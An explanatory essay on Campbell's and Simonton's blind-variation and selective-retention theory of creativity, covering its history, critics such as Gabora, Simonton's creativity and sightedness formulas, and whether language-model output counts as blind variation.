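# Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention: Simonton's Combinatorial Model and Machine Creativity

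## The two-step account of creative thought and the dispute over Darwin

Blind variation and selective retention (BVSR) is a psychological theory about where new ideas come from. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed it in 1960, and Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, has been its main advocate since the 1980s. One of Simonton's examples is a late step in the discovery of the structure of DNA, when James Watson was shuffling cardboard models of the four DNA bases to see how they would line up inside the double helix. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Watson knew one of four available combinations had to work but not which one, so each had about a one in four chance of being right. He tried them until he found the one that fit. The chemist Erwin Chargaff had already reported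 that DNA contains as much adenine as thymine and as much guanine as cytosine. This would have narrowed the search considerably, but on Simonton's account Watson did not use it.

In this theory, a person produces candidate ideas without knowing which are good, then tests them and keeps the ones that work. Campbell called the candidates "thought trials", but they are now usually called variations. "Blind" means that the creator doesn't know how good an idea is when it occurs to them. This ignorance comes in degrees. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the textbook formula already knows it will work, and nobody would call the solution creative.

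The two-step account makes no mention of consciousness, talent or understanding, which raises the question of whether machines can be creative. Programs have generated and tested candidates for decades, and language models now produce as many ideas as a user asks for. If creativity consists of the two steps, these programs may already have it. The answer depends largely on what "blind" and "selective" require, which psychologists debated for a long time, mostly in terms of Darwin's theory.

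### From Bain to Campbell

The idea is older than the *Origin of Species*. In *The Senses and the Intellect* (1855), the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain wrote that invention depends so much on chance that "the only hope of success is to multiply the chances" by running more experiments. He therefore thought inventors needed unusual energy. Bain published four years before Darwin, so he cannot have taken the idea from him, and Darwin did not take it from Bain either. According to Simonton, a family friend named Fanny recommended Bain's book to Darwin while he was writing the *Origin*, and Darwin bought it but never read it.

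The philosopher and psychologist William James tied the idea to Darwin in *Great Men and their Environment*, a lecture to the Harvard Natural History Society that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in October 1880. It draws a parallel, which James believed nobody had noticed, between social evolution and Darwin's account of animals. James was arguing against Herbert Spencer, who held that the environment shapes the mind by repetition, so that two thoughts become linked to the degree that the matching things occur together in the world. James accepted this for habit and memory but not for new conceptions. Those begin, he wrote, as "random images, fancies, accidental out-births of spontaneous variation", which the outer world then confirms or refutes. He compared expecting a heap of facts to make a brain conceive their law to expecting a chemist's notebook to write down the name of the substance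 under analysis. He also held that good and bad ideas have the same origin, including Aristotle's logic, which he thought immortal, and Aristotle's physics, which he thought absurd. This is already close to what Campbell would mean by blindness, since a person cannot tell from how an idea arises whether to trust it.

In his lecture slides *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation (and Selective Retention)*, Simonton once read James differently, as saying that society selects the individual genius rather than the idea. That reading fits the part of the essay about great men, but in the closing part James applies the Darwinian distinction directly to conceptions and hypotheses.

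The best-known first-hand account comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. He had spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide "until pairs interlocked, so to speak, making a stable combination", a line quoted in Simonton's slides. By morning he had shown that such functions did exist. Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind forms many combinations blindly, and that only the few that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious. The mathematician then checks them consciously, because the feeling of certainty is sometimes mistaken.

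Both sides in the later dispute can cite Poincaré in support. He says the combinations form blindly, but also that earlier conscious work determines which elements can combine, so the combinations draw on only part of what the mathematician knows. He thought the real labour was choosing among them, by rules he believed were too delicate for any machine to apply.

Campbell's article, "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes", appeared in *Psychological Review* in 1960. He was less interested in artists and inventors than in how any creature gains new knowledge. His boldest claim, which Gary Cziko quotes in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, is that blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Someone at the limit of what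 they know cannot tell beforehand which next step is right, so they have to try things, and some of those things will be wrong.

Cziko concedes that the argument, put this briefly, may be true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. He answers that a tautology is still true, and that evidence could count against Campbell's version, which is a claim about all genuine increases in knowledge. But it is hard to see what that evidence would be without a definition of "blind".

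As Simonton describes it, Campbell's article gives examples of blindness and a few criteria for it but no definition. By 1974 Campbell was trying out "unjustified" in place of "blind", after the philosophical formula of knowledge as justified true belief. He did not define creativity at all. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the missing definitions may be why the controversy went unresolved for half a century. He faults both defenders and critics for arguing about whether creativity needs blindness without defining either term. Campbell also gave psychologists nothing to measure. Two years after Campbell's article, Sarnoff Mednick published a theory of creativity as remote association in the same journal, along with a test that researchers could give to students. By Simonton's count, Mednick's paper has drawn more than 5,500 citations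 and Campbell's well over 3,000.

Philosophers were more receptive, partly because Karl Popper was making a similar case about science at almost the same time. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper held that scientists cannot derive theories from observations, and instead guess and then try to prove the guess wrong. Principia Cybernetica's *The trial-and-error method*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of systems theory, treats Popper's method, Campbell's BVSR and the "generate and test" procedure of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as a single mechanism. They are similar, but in Popper's account rival scientists largely do the refuting in public, through experiments, while a person can complete a thought trial in Campbell's sense privately, within a second.

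### Simonton's Darwinian version

Simonton took his doctorate with one of Campbell's students. In the mid-1980s he adopted Campbell's theory and changed it in ways he later regretted. His 1988 book *Scientific Genius* set out his chance-configuration theory. A scientist's mind holds a large stock of elements, such as facts, images, principles and techniques, which combine by chance. Most combinations fall apart at once. A few hold together as stable "configurations", and the scientist keeps these, works them into a form that other people can follow and offers them to colleagues, who also select among them. The theory plainly draws on Poincaré's image of colliding ideas. Simonton added the reliance on chance, which Campbell had never required. The psychologist Hans Eysenck still wrote of a "Simonton-Campbell" theory, though Campbell had no part in it.

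Simonton also moved the theory from thought trials to finished works, because researchers can count a dead composer's compositions but not his or her thoughts. This led to the equal-odds rule, the claim that the share of a creator's works that succeed does not depend on how many works the creator makes.

Simonton fully adopted the Darwinian label in 1999, in a journal article subtitled "Is the creative process Darwinian?" and a book on *Darwinian Perspectives on Creativity*. In his slides he traced the idea from Darwin through Francis Galton and James to Campbell, and he presented biological evolution, the conditioning of animals by reward and creative problem solving as three manifestations of one process. The comparison was attractive because Darwin had explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings without a designer, and a theory of ideas with the same reach would have been a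 major achievement. Robert Sternberg, a leading researcher on intelligence, was unconvinced, and in a reply to the 1999 article he compared the theory to a "conventional religious faith".

### Gabora's and Dasgupta's objections

Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, made the most detailed case against the label in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2011). She begins by saying that natural selection is meant to explain how heritable traits become more or less common in a population over generations. For example, black moths spread on black trees because predators find the pale ones. She then goes through the requirements for such an explanation and argues that creative thought does not meet them.

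Natural selection needs variation that is close to random. If moths tended to have darker young whenever the trees darkened, that tendency would cause the change and selection would explain little of it. Gabora argues that human thought is full of such tendencies, since expertise, strategy and association all push a creator towards promising ideas before any testing begins. She traces this to how memory stores items, which allows one item to bring to mind another that shares its features, even if the person has never connected them before. A creative mind can therefore work with a few possibilities, generated "intelligently", where a random process would need a great many.

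Simonton had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2007 by protesting that no Darwinian theory requires random selection. Gabora replied, fairly, that she had said random *variation*. Still, her premise that Darwinian theory requires random variation is somewhat too strong. Standard summaries of natural selection list variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction as the requirements, and selection can still act on variations that are biased towards the useful. But the stronger that bias is, the less of the result is due to selection, which is a problem for a theory that attributes most of the result to selection.

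Gabora also doubts that ideas can be rival variants. Two organisms are variants because they descend from a common ancestor, and a population is a set of organisms that can interbreed. Ideas have no such boundaries. Thoughts of cars influence stop signs, toy trucks, paintings of stop signs and songs about toy trucks, and there is no principled way to tell which of these descends from which. Simonton had written that two variants are enough for the theory to apply. Gabora saw this as a further problem, because a process that generates variants without foresight needs many of them to have a reasonable chance of success.

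Simonton and Gabora also disagreed about context. Selection compares rivals against a common standard, but a person has ideas one after another, and each idea changes the standard for the next, if only because the person now knows that the last one was wrong. They debated this using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Simonton argued that new sketches do not replace old ones but accumulate, so the artist can choose among them side by side. Gabora thought this accumulation was irrelevant. In her view, all that matters is whether drawing one sketch changed how Picasso judged the next, and she thought it must have.

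Simonton asked whether she would at least accept notebooks, which preserve an idea exactly as the creator first had it. She would not, and gave the example of a designer who is stuck on a new kind of chair. He goes home, throws beanbags to his baby, and returns to the same drawing the next morning. Now he sees that if a small beanbag takes the shape of a hand, a big one could take the shape of a body, so his idea has changed even though the drawing has not. This is a good example against Darwinian populations, but it suits Campbell rather well, because the designer did not throw the beanbags in order to invent a chair and still had to test whether people could sit in one.

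Gabora's remaining premise is that ideas, unlike organisms, pass on acquired changes. A child does not inherit its mother's tattoo, and natural selection explains how lineages adapt even though such changes are lost. But if a friend tells you something and you reframe it before passing it on, the next listener gets your version. Gabora argues that where changes like this pass freely from one holder to the next, they swamp anything that slow selection across generations could achieve. Simonton replied that Darwin himself had proposed a mechanism for inheriting acquired characteristics, pangenesis, so it was an anachronism to hold creativity to a stricter standard. Gabora answered that pangenesis was never part of the theory of natural selection and conflicts with it. Simonton is nearer the truth on the history, because Darwin gave the inherited effects of use and disuse a supporting role in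 the *Origin* itself. But this does not save Simonton's position, because change that comes from deliberate revision does not come from selection, whatever Darwin believed.

Subrata Dasgupta, a computer scientist who also writes on the history of creativity, challenged the Darwinian account in a 2004 article, "Is Creativity a Darwinian Process?", and criticized Simonton's version further in 2011. Simonton counts him among those who objected to the whole idea of Darwinian creativity. Gabora's argument is about what a theory of evolution can explain, while Dasgupta's relies on historical episodes of discovery and invention. He finds that people in these episodes worked towards goals with a great deal of relevant knowledge, and he argues that candidates produced in that way are not blind. His objection therefore still applies if the word "Darwinian" is dropped.

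### What Simonton took back

Simonton began to back away from the link to Darwin around 2010. In *Abstracts 400-599*, a list of his publications with summaries, he presents a 2012 paper as proof that the theory's value does not depend on "any specious association with Darwin's theory of evolution". In a set of slides, *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015), he lists the *Origin of Species* as a possible antecedent, follows it with "NO!" and names Bain instead.

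Simonton made his full admission in 2022, when he wrote about himself in the third person and called some of his changes to Campbell's theory "clearly unwarranted". He had called the theory Darwinian, although Campbell had taken pains to keep it independent of Darwin and had not even cited him. He had also equated blind variation with random variation, which Campbell had never said was required. Simonton also gave up extending the theory from thought trials to finished works, and therefore stopped using the equal-odds rule to test it.

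What he keeps is blindness as ignorance of an idea's usefulness. Random variations are all blind in this sense, but so are the steps of a planned, systematic search. A radar beam sweeps every direction in a fixed order and is no more likely to point where the aircraft is than anywhere else. Simonton's earlier slides had already used this example, together with BACON, a program that rediscovered Kepler's third law from figures for the planets' orbital periods (P) and distances from the sun (D). As the slides lay it out, the program tries P/D, then P²/D, then P/D², and so on through the simpler formulas until P²/D³ comes out the same for every planet. No dice are involved. (The real BACON was a little cleverer than this. It used trends in the data to decide what to compute next, which gave it some of the guidance that Gabora and Dasgupta see in people.)

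Simonton would rather drop the Darwinian label and treat evolution as another example of the same general process as creative thought, not as the model for it. Cziko calls this broader view universal selection theory, which holds that many kinds of fit between a system and its surroundings come from trying variants and keeping the ones that work. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, another chapter of Cziko's book, draws on the history of biology. When biologists have seen something that looks like learning, they have tended to assume that the environment instructs the organism, and to find out later that it selects. For instance, they thought that individual bacteria adapted to whatever was killing them, until Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that resistant bacteria arise before the danger does. Simonton hesitates even over the broader view, because Campbell's loose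 account of blindness left it uncertain whether Campbell's theory is a selection theory of this kind.

Much of Gabora's case no longer applies once BVSR is not called Darwinian. Common ancestry, interbreeding populations and the fate of acquired traits matter to explaining how lineages adapt over generations, but not to explaining how a person finds the right key by trying several in a lock. Gabora anticipated this reply and objected that a non-Darwinian BVSR is still a selection theory. On this view, selection theories exist to explain how change accumulates when each generation's acquired traits are lost, a problem that does not arise for minds. That may be why biologists needed selection, but trial and error can still work where the problem is absent.

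Her point about context is harder to dismiss. Simonton now scores an idea by how useful it is when the creator settles on the finished product. This applies the same standard to every candidate, but it leaves out what a failed idea can contribute along the way. A sketch that Picasso abandoned would score zero, even though it may have been worth drawing because it changed what he wanted from the painting.

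The objection about guidance also still holds, as a question of degree. Simonton accepts that prior knowledge makes an idea less blind, and he complains that critics treat blindness as all or nothing. But if an idea can be partly guided and partly blind, researchers have to ask how blind creative thought is, rather than whether it is blind. That means finding out how much the generating step contributes to a good idea and how much is left to testing, which could differ between a physicist and a poet.

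Retreating from Darwin exposes the theory to its most damaging criticism. Without Darwin, Gabora writes, the theory amounts to the assertion that people generate ideas blindly and then select among them. Psychologists already had two-stage theories, such as the "geneplore" model (from "generate" and "explore"), and in practice people produce and explore ideas in ways that are hard to separate. Simonton partly concedes the point. He says that once creativity includes surprise by definition, BVSR follows from the definition and can look like a tautology. He replies that it still makes predictions. Creators should produce many useless candidates for each useful one, and the candidates should not improve steadily from first to last. If highly creative people generally got their best ideas on the first try, he writes, the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity. This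 makes the theory testable, though its scope is more modest than that of Campbell's claim about all genuine increases in knowledge.

### How language models produce text

Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, make it especially hard to say how much information about an idea's quality already goes into generating it. Developers start by splitting a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. In training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the numbers to make that token more likely, repeating this over trillions of tokens. To write, the program repeatedly draws a token according to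 the probabilities and adds it to the text, which is called sampling. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. Before release, the model also goes through post-training, in which it writes many answers, people or automatic graders score them (a grader might be a program that checks the result of a sum), and further adjustments make the kinds of answer that scored well more probable. A sentence from a finished model is therefore a random draw from probabilities shaped by earlier selection, first by what people thought worth writing down and then by what the graders rewarded. However random the draw, an idea it produces is blind in Simonton's sense only if those probabilities carry little information about whether the idea is any good.

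## Originality, utility and surprise as measurable quantities

If blindness comes in degrees, the theory needs a way to measure how blind and how creative an idea is, which Campbell never offered. Simonton describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1 and uses them to calculate its creativity and its sightedness, the degree to which a person produced the idea because they already knew it would work.

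### Two criteria or three

Most psychologists who define creativity (many do not) say that a creative idea must be original and also effective, useful or fitting, depending on who is writing. Psychologists call this the standard definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that scholars often find it in Kant, who held that artistic genius requires more than originality because "there can be original nonsense".

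Some researchers add a third criterion to originality and utility. The philosopher Margaret Boden requires an idea to be "new, surprising, and valuable". The psychologist Teresa Amabile requires that no known procedure leads straight to the answer. The US Patent Office grants patents only to inventions that are new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, adopted the Patent Office's tests but replaced "nonobvious" with "surprising". He also made all three a matter of degree, so an idea can be somewhat original and fairly useful, whereas a patent examiner can only say yes or no.

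Simonton illustrates the difference with the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald explained this result within the physics of the day by proposing that moving objects contract. Einstein derived the same equations from new principles in his theory of special relativity. Simonton argues that the explanations are equally creative on the two-part definition, but that Einstein's is more creative once the third criterion is added, because he relied less on what physicists already knew. The example is imperfect because relativity also explained much more, which arguably made it more useful too.

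### The three numbers

A classic laboratory puzzle shows what the numbers stand for. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together using objects in the room. An obvious solution was to lengthen one cord with an extension cord. People usually needed a hint before they thought of tying pliers to one cord, swinging it like a pendulum and catching it while holding the other.

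- The **initial probability**, p, is how likely the idea is to come up at the start. The extension cord has a high p and the pliers a low one. At p = 1 the idea is the first thing to come to mind, and at p = 0 it comes only after a break or a chance prompt. Originality is 1 − p.
- The **utility**, u, is how far the finished idea does what it has to do. In Maier's puzzle u is 0 or 1, because the cords end up tied or they don't. Edison's light-bulb filament had to meet several requirements, including durability, so its u could be the share of them that it met.
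- The **prior knowledge**, v, is how well the person knew that utility before testing the idea. Complete ignorance is 0, a hunch is about .5 and certainty is 1. Surprise is 1 − v.

All three describe one person's state of mind while working on one problem. Simonton combines them into two scores, personal creativity (c) and sightedness (s):

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

s = p × u × v

Utility raises both scores. Probability and prior knowledge raise sightedness and lower creativity. Four invented ideas show how this works out:

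| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity (c) | Sightedness (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | .8 | .9 | .95 | .01 | .68 |
| Lucky guess | .8 | .9 | .1 | .16 | .07 |
| Stray failure | .05 | .05 | .1 | .04 | below .01 |
| Stray success | .05 | .9 | .1 | .77 | below .01 |

The habit and the lucky guess differ only in what the person knew beforehand. Because the stray failure and the stray success differ only in whether they worked, the person who has them needs a test to tell them apart. Simonton bases his argument that creative ideas must be blind on this second comparison.

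High scores are hard to reach. An idea with p = .1, u = .9 and v = .5 sounds impressive but scores only .41. A score of 1 requires p = 0, u = 1 and v = 0. Simonton gives Archimedes in his bath as the model case.

Creativity can never exceed 1 − p in this formula, so, oddly, a person whose very first thought is brilliant scores close to zero. With p at .8, c cannot rise above .2 however little the person knew. Simonton was therefore mistaken when he wrote in 2012 that a very useful idea with a fairly high probability would remain creative because c approaches 1 as v approaches 0. He could reply that an idea that comes at once took this person no effort. But c would then measure how far someone went beyond their own habits, and a poet with excellent habits would score low.

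### Why the terms multiply

The score is the product of originality, utility and surprise, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. If the three were added, an idea could make up for a complete failure on one criterion by doing well on the others. A reinvented wheel would get full marks for utility, and an airplane made of cinder blocks would get full marks for originality. Ideas can still reach the same score in different ways. An idea with originality .5, utility 1 and surprise .5 scores .25, as does one with originality 1, utility .5 and surprise .5. In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), Simonton expects pure research to lean towards originality or surprise (a new phenomenon in astrophysics) and applied research towards utility (a vaccine).

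Multiplication can also make highly creative ideas rare. Suppose originality, utility and surprise vary independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their product exceeds .5 only about three times in a hundred, and .75 about three times in a thousand. Their average exceeds .5 half the time and .75 about seven times in a hundred. Simonton finds the distribution of averages implausible, since scientists mostly do routine work. The lopsided distribution of products depends on how the three scores are distributed, although Simonton (2017) claims otherwise in the lecture *Creativity, Automaticity, Irrationality, Fortuity, Fantasy, and Other Contingencies*. If all of someone's ideas scored at least .8 on each criterion, none would have a c below .51. Multiplication makes highly creative ideas rare only if most ideas are weak on at least one criterion, which is a plausible claim about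 people but does not follow from the formula.

### Originality without surprise

An improbable idea need not be surprising. Simonton illustrates this with two equally improbable strings of digits from a random number generator, 5446322662 and 9999999999. The first fits what people already believe. Only the second would surprise them, because it suggests that the program is broken and so makes them change their beliefs.

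This shows that improbability and surprise differ, but it illustrates the formula poorly, because surprise in the formula means learning how useful something is, and neither string is useful for anything. The Pelton water wheel is a better example. Two inventors in the California goldfields of the 1870s, Hesse and Pelton, independently arrived at the same wheel. To Hesse it was a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device, and he didn't bother to apply for a patent. Pelton came to it through a chance event with splashing water, and he did apply. Simonton treats the two wheels as equally new and equally useful, and concludes that Pelton's was more creative because it surprised him more. Improbability and surprise are hard to separate even here, since an idea that struck Hesse as obvious was presumably also more likely to occur to him.

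### Eight types of response

Simonton (2016) argued in *Defining Creativity* that a definition of creative ideas is incomplete without a definition of uncreative ones. If originality, utility and surprise are each either high or low, there are eight combinations, and only one of them is creative.

| p | u | v | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Explicit expertise | Calling the emergency number in an emergency |
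| Low | Low | High | Implicit expertise | A physicist never considers a perpetual motion machine |
| High | Low | High | Irrational perseveration | A compulsive gambler places another bet |
| Low | High | High | Irrational suppression | A heart patient refuses pills he knows he needs |
| High | High | Low | Lucky guess | A hiker always turns right at forks, and right is correct |
| High | Low | Low | Problem finding | A trusted theory's prediction fails |
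| Low | Low | Low | Mind wandering or tinkering | Someone toys with a piano |
| Low | High | Low | Creative idea | The pliers become a pendulum |

In the first four rows, the person already knows how useful the response is. The two kinds of expertise are doing what works and avoiding what doesn't, as a rational person would. In the two irrational types, the person does the opposite. In the last four rows, the person doesn't know this, so a likely response can be useless, or an unlikely one useful, without the person being irrational. Several uncreative types still contribute to creativity. A failed prediction can reveal a problem worth solving, as the Michelson-Morley result did, and tinkering occasionally produces something that works.

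Simonton uses the table to argue against the two-part definition. Without v, explicit expertise looks the same as a lucky guess, and a creative idea looks the same as irrational suppression. He also argues that a very useful idea could have a low initial probability in a rational person only if they didn't know it was useful.

The argument is good, but it also weakens Simonton's case for a third criterion. If a rational person's original and useful ideas are always surprising, the standard definition already picks out the right ideas, and adding surprise mainly excludes the heart patient. Surprise matters more between the extremes, where it changes an idea's degree of creativity. It also makes explicit the ignorance that BVSR is about and that the standard definition leaves unstated.

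### Ten thousand imaginary ideas

In his slides *What is a creative idea?* (2015), Simonton simulated 10,000 ideas to see what the two formulas imply together. He gave each idea random values of p, u and v, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and calculated its creativity and sightedness. A plot of one score against the other forms a rough triangle. Highly sighted ideas all have low creativity. Ideas with almost no sightedness range from very low to very high creativity, and most score near the bottom.

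The upper edge of the triangle follows from the formulas. For a given sightedness, creativity is greatest when u = 1 and p = v, which gives a maximum of (1 − √s)². This maximum is .25 at s = .25 and about .09 at s = .5. Simonton's example of an idea that is partly guided and still somewhat creative has p = .5, u = 1 and v = .5, so c and s are both .25. No idea with that sightedness can be more creative.

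Simonton also tried a version in which ideas known to be useful had to be correspondingly probable, as they would be for a rational person, and the plot hardly changed. But no version of the simulation contains any information about people. The computer applied two definitions to random numbers, so the triangle would look the same whatever ideas people had. Simonton partly anticipates this objection. He writes that a plot of bachelors against unmarried men would be a single dull point, whereas his definitions have consequences that are not obvious. He is right, and such consequences can be informative, as a theorem can. Whether real ideas fall inside the triangle as he expects depends on whether his three numbers capture what people mean by creativity.

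An idea with a low s is not always blind. A physicist who rules out perpetual motion already knows that the idea has no utility, yet s is zero because u is zero. Simonton used to define blindness as 1 − s, which would make this idea completely blind. In his 2022 revision, he measures blindness by v alone.

### Creative for whom?

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently, and nobody thinks the second to do so was uncreative. Boden deals with such cases by separating psychological creativity, which requires an idea to be new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, which requires that nobody has had it before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any idea new in history is also new to its creator, so psychological creativity is the more basic kind.

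Simonton distinguishes personal creativity, which the creator judges, from consensual creativity, which other people judge. He treats this as a counterpart of Boden's distinction, but they differ slightly, because hers concerns who the idea is new to and his concerns who judges it. For example, a historian can judge that calculus was new to Newton, and a creator can judge, perhaps wrongly, that his own theory is the first of its kind in history.

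The formula for c covers only personal creativity. That suits BVSR, since creators have to decide which ideas are worth showing before anyone else can judge them. It also explains how Pelton's wheel could be more creative than Hesse's identical one, even though a patent examiner, judging the wheels themselves, would consider them the same invention.

The simplest way to get a consensual score is to average the scores that everyone in the field would give. *What is a creative idea?* gives a formula for this average in a field of roughly 250 to 600 people, and adds the variance of the scores as a measure of disagreement. The variance matters because the average would be .5 both if everyone found an idea middling and if half the field gave it .9 and the other half .1. In a later set of slides, also called *Defining Creativity* (2021), Simonton concludes that averaging "won't work well". Film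 critics, moviegoers and people in the industry disagree about films, prejudice affects judgements, and what goes viral may not last. A physicist can guess fairly well what other physicists will think of an idea, but a poet has much less basis for such a guess. Simonton says that once these factors are included, creativity is no longer purely psychological.

### Definitions without utility

Some researchers would drop usefulness from the definition of creativity. The psychologist Robert Weisberg proposed in 2015 that a product is creative if it is new and someone made it intentionally, whether or not anyone ever values it. One argument for this is that value changes with time and culture. Ernest Meissonier, for example, was among the most admired French painters of his day and is now little known, while Vincent van Gogh became famous only after his death. A definition that includes value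 would imply that van Gogh became creative after he died and that Meissonier gradually ceased to count as having been creative.

Later changes in taste are a serious problem for consensual creativity, but they have little effect on c, because the u in Simonton's formula is the creator's own assessment when the work is finished.

In *Creativity Without Value*, the philosophers Hills and Bird raise a harder case, an imagined torture device that is elaborate but kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer. It fails even by its maker's standards, yet they think it could still be creative. On Simonton's formula, u is zero, so c is zero too. Simonton accepts this result for perpetual motion machines, however ingenious. *Against creativity* instead defines creativity in terms of imagination and argues that being more creative often gets in the way of producing something valuable.

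Simonton replies that originality without usefulness is too easy, and that nobody would bother to teach creativity in schools or businesses if that were all it meant. This is a good reason to want useful ideas, but it doesn't show that an ingenious failure is uncreative, and people do call such failures creative. Simonton also says that without utility it no longer matters what the creator knew about it, which would end the debate over BVSR. That doesn't seem to follow, because one could drop u and keep v, so that an idea is creative if it is original and its maker had to test it to find out whether it worked. The torture device would then qualify, and blind variation would still have a part in producing it, but selection would no longer affect whether an idea is creative.

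### Whether the numbers can be measured

Simonton uses the formula mainly to define what creativity means. *What is a creative idea?* compares it to Newton's F = ma, which holds whatever units people use. Physicists could test Newton's law because they had separate ways to measure force, mass and acceleration, but originality, utility and surprise are harder to measure.

Utility is the easiest to measure, at least where a task has clear requirements. Simonton suggests estimating an idea's probability from how early it comes up or how long it takes, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, but he doesn't say which conversion is right. A researcher also can't have the same person start the problem afresh a hundred times to see how often the idea occurs. It is easy to count the share of people who think of the idea, as in Maier's puzzle, but that share measures the idea's originality within a group,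 and an idea that is rare in the group may be habitual for one member.

Prior knowledge is the hardest to measure, partly because Simonton has described it in different ways. In 2012 he defined v as the person's expectation that the idea would work. Later he defined it as knowledge of how useful the idea is. A physicist who was sure that the Michelson-Morley experiment would detect the ether had a high expectation but no knowledge. To measure v in the later sense, a researcher therefore has to know whether people were right as well as how confident they were. The example of Watson's cardboard models, in which v is .25 for each of four possible pairings, seems to return to the earlier sense.

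*Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility* (Tsao, Ting and Johnson, 2019) defines surprise as the change in how useful an idea seems. A researcher could ask people to estimate an idea's usefulness before and after testing it, and take the difference. This relies on people estimating honestly before they know the result, and the question might make them evaluate an idea they would otherwise have just tried.

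A further difficulty is that the ranking of ideas can depend on how researchers convert ratings to scores. *Scientific Creativity* suggests that they can easily convert ratings or rankings to numbers between 0 and 1. But multiplying the scores only makes sense if zero means that the quality is completely absent, as Simonton himself said in 2012. Suppose judges rate two ideas from 1 to 7 on originality, utility and surprise. One idea gets 7, 7 and 1, and the other gets 3 on everything. If a researcher subtracts 1 from each rating and divides by 6, the first idea scores 0 and the second .04, so the second is more creative. If the researcher divides the same ratings by 7 instead, the first scores .14 and the second .08, and the order reverses.

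A score such as .77 is therefore best read as an illustration. Whether creativity rises or falls with each quantity is more reliable than the score itself, because it doesn't depend on the choice of scale. For example, if two ideas are equally original and useful, the one whose success the creator was less able to foresee should never score lower on creativity.

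## What makes a variation blind, and why creativity is said to need it

Whether creativity needs blind variation depends on what "blind" means, and the definition has changed several times. Campbell wrote that a blind variation is independent of the conditions in which it occurs, and that a correct trial is no more likely to occur at one point in a series of trials than at another. In 2011 Simonton tried a statistic that compares how probable a person's ideas are with what the person knows about their usefulness. He later called this measure incorrect and replaced it with 1 − s, where s is an idea's sightedness. For a set of ideas, he subtracted their average sightedness from 1. By 2022 he was using only v, the person's prior knowledge of an idea's usefulness, so an idea becomes less blind as v rises, however probable or useful it is.

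This is the simplest of his definitions and the closest to Campbell's later term, "unjustified". It defines blindness by what the person knows about an idea, however the idea arose.

### Blind but not random

A systematic search can be blind, like a radar beam that sweeps every direction in a fixed order. Simonton's *Creative Thoughts as Acts of Free Will* gives an everyday example. A school-leaver with no idea what to study reads through a university's alphabetical list of about 100 subjects, from Aerospace Science to Women's Studies. She checks the requirements of each and finds that Ecological Management and Restoration suits her perfectly. Her search isn't random, but it is blind because she doesn't know whether a subject will suit her until she reads its entry. With p at 1/100, u at 1 and v near 0, her choice has a creativity of about .99, which seems high for a choice made by reading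 through a list.

Simonton also holds that all random variations are blind, but one of his footnotes suggests an exception. In a lecture on free will, William James wondered whether to walk home by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. Simonton gives each street a p of .5, a u of 1 and a v of 1, because James knew that both led home. If James had tossed a coin for a suggestion, the suggestion would have been random, but he would have known that it would work. Randomness ensures that merit has no influence on which option comes up, but the person may still know the options' merits.

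### Blind but purposeful and expert

People can search blindly even when they create on purpose, because they can know exactly what they want without knowing what will provide it. Edison wanted a filament that was cheap and durable, had a high electrical resistance and glowed brightly for 13½ hours. He could judge each material against these requirements, but he didn't know beforehand which would meet them. Some critics, including Sternberg, objected that people create on purpose, whereas Darwin's theory has no place for intentions. But Simonton thinks that blind search takes more determination than other kinds of work, because most of the attempts fail.

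Experts can also be blind, where their knowledge of what works and what doesn't runs out. Simonton's main example is Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the Moon when there were no experts in telescopic astronomy. His training in drawing helped him to see the patches of light and dark as mountains, and Simonton describes this success as resting partly and "blindly" on an artistic hobby. Galileo knew a great deal about shading, but he had not learned it in order to study the Moon. A critic could reply that this knowledge made the right idea much more likely to occur to him, and most of the dispute about blindness concerns this objection.

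### Blindness as uncertainty

Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) instead define blindness as how unsure a person is about an idea's usefulness. They represent the person's beliefs as a bell curve over the possible values, centered on the person's best guess. The width of the curve is the blindness. Testing the idea gives the person a new curve, usually a narrower one. Surprise is the distance between the centers of the two curves, divided by √2 times the width of the original curve.

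They then calculate how much the person has learned. If r is the old width divided by the new one and S is the surprise,

learning = ln r − ½ + 1/(2r²) + S²

and the creativity of the idea is its utility multiplied by this learning. Surprise counts for more than the reduction in blindness, because it enters as a square and the reduction mainly as a logarithm. Making a belief ten times as precise without moving it produces about 1.8 units of learning. Moving it by three widths without making it more precise produces 4.5.

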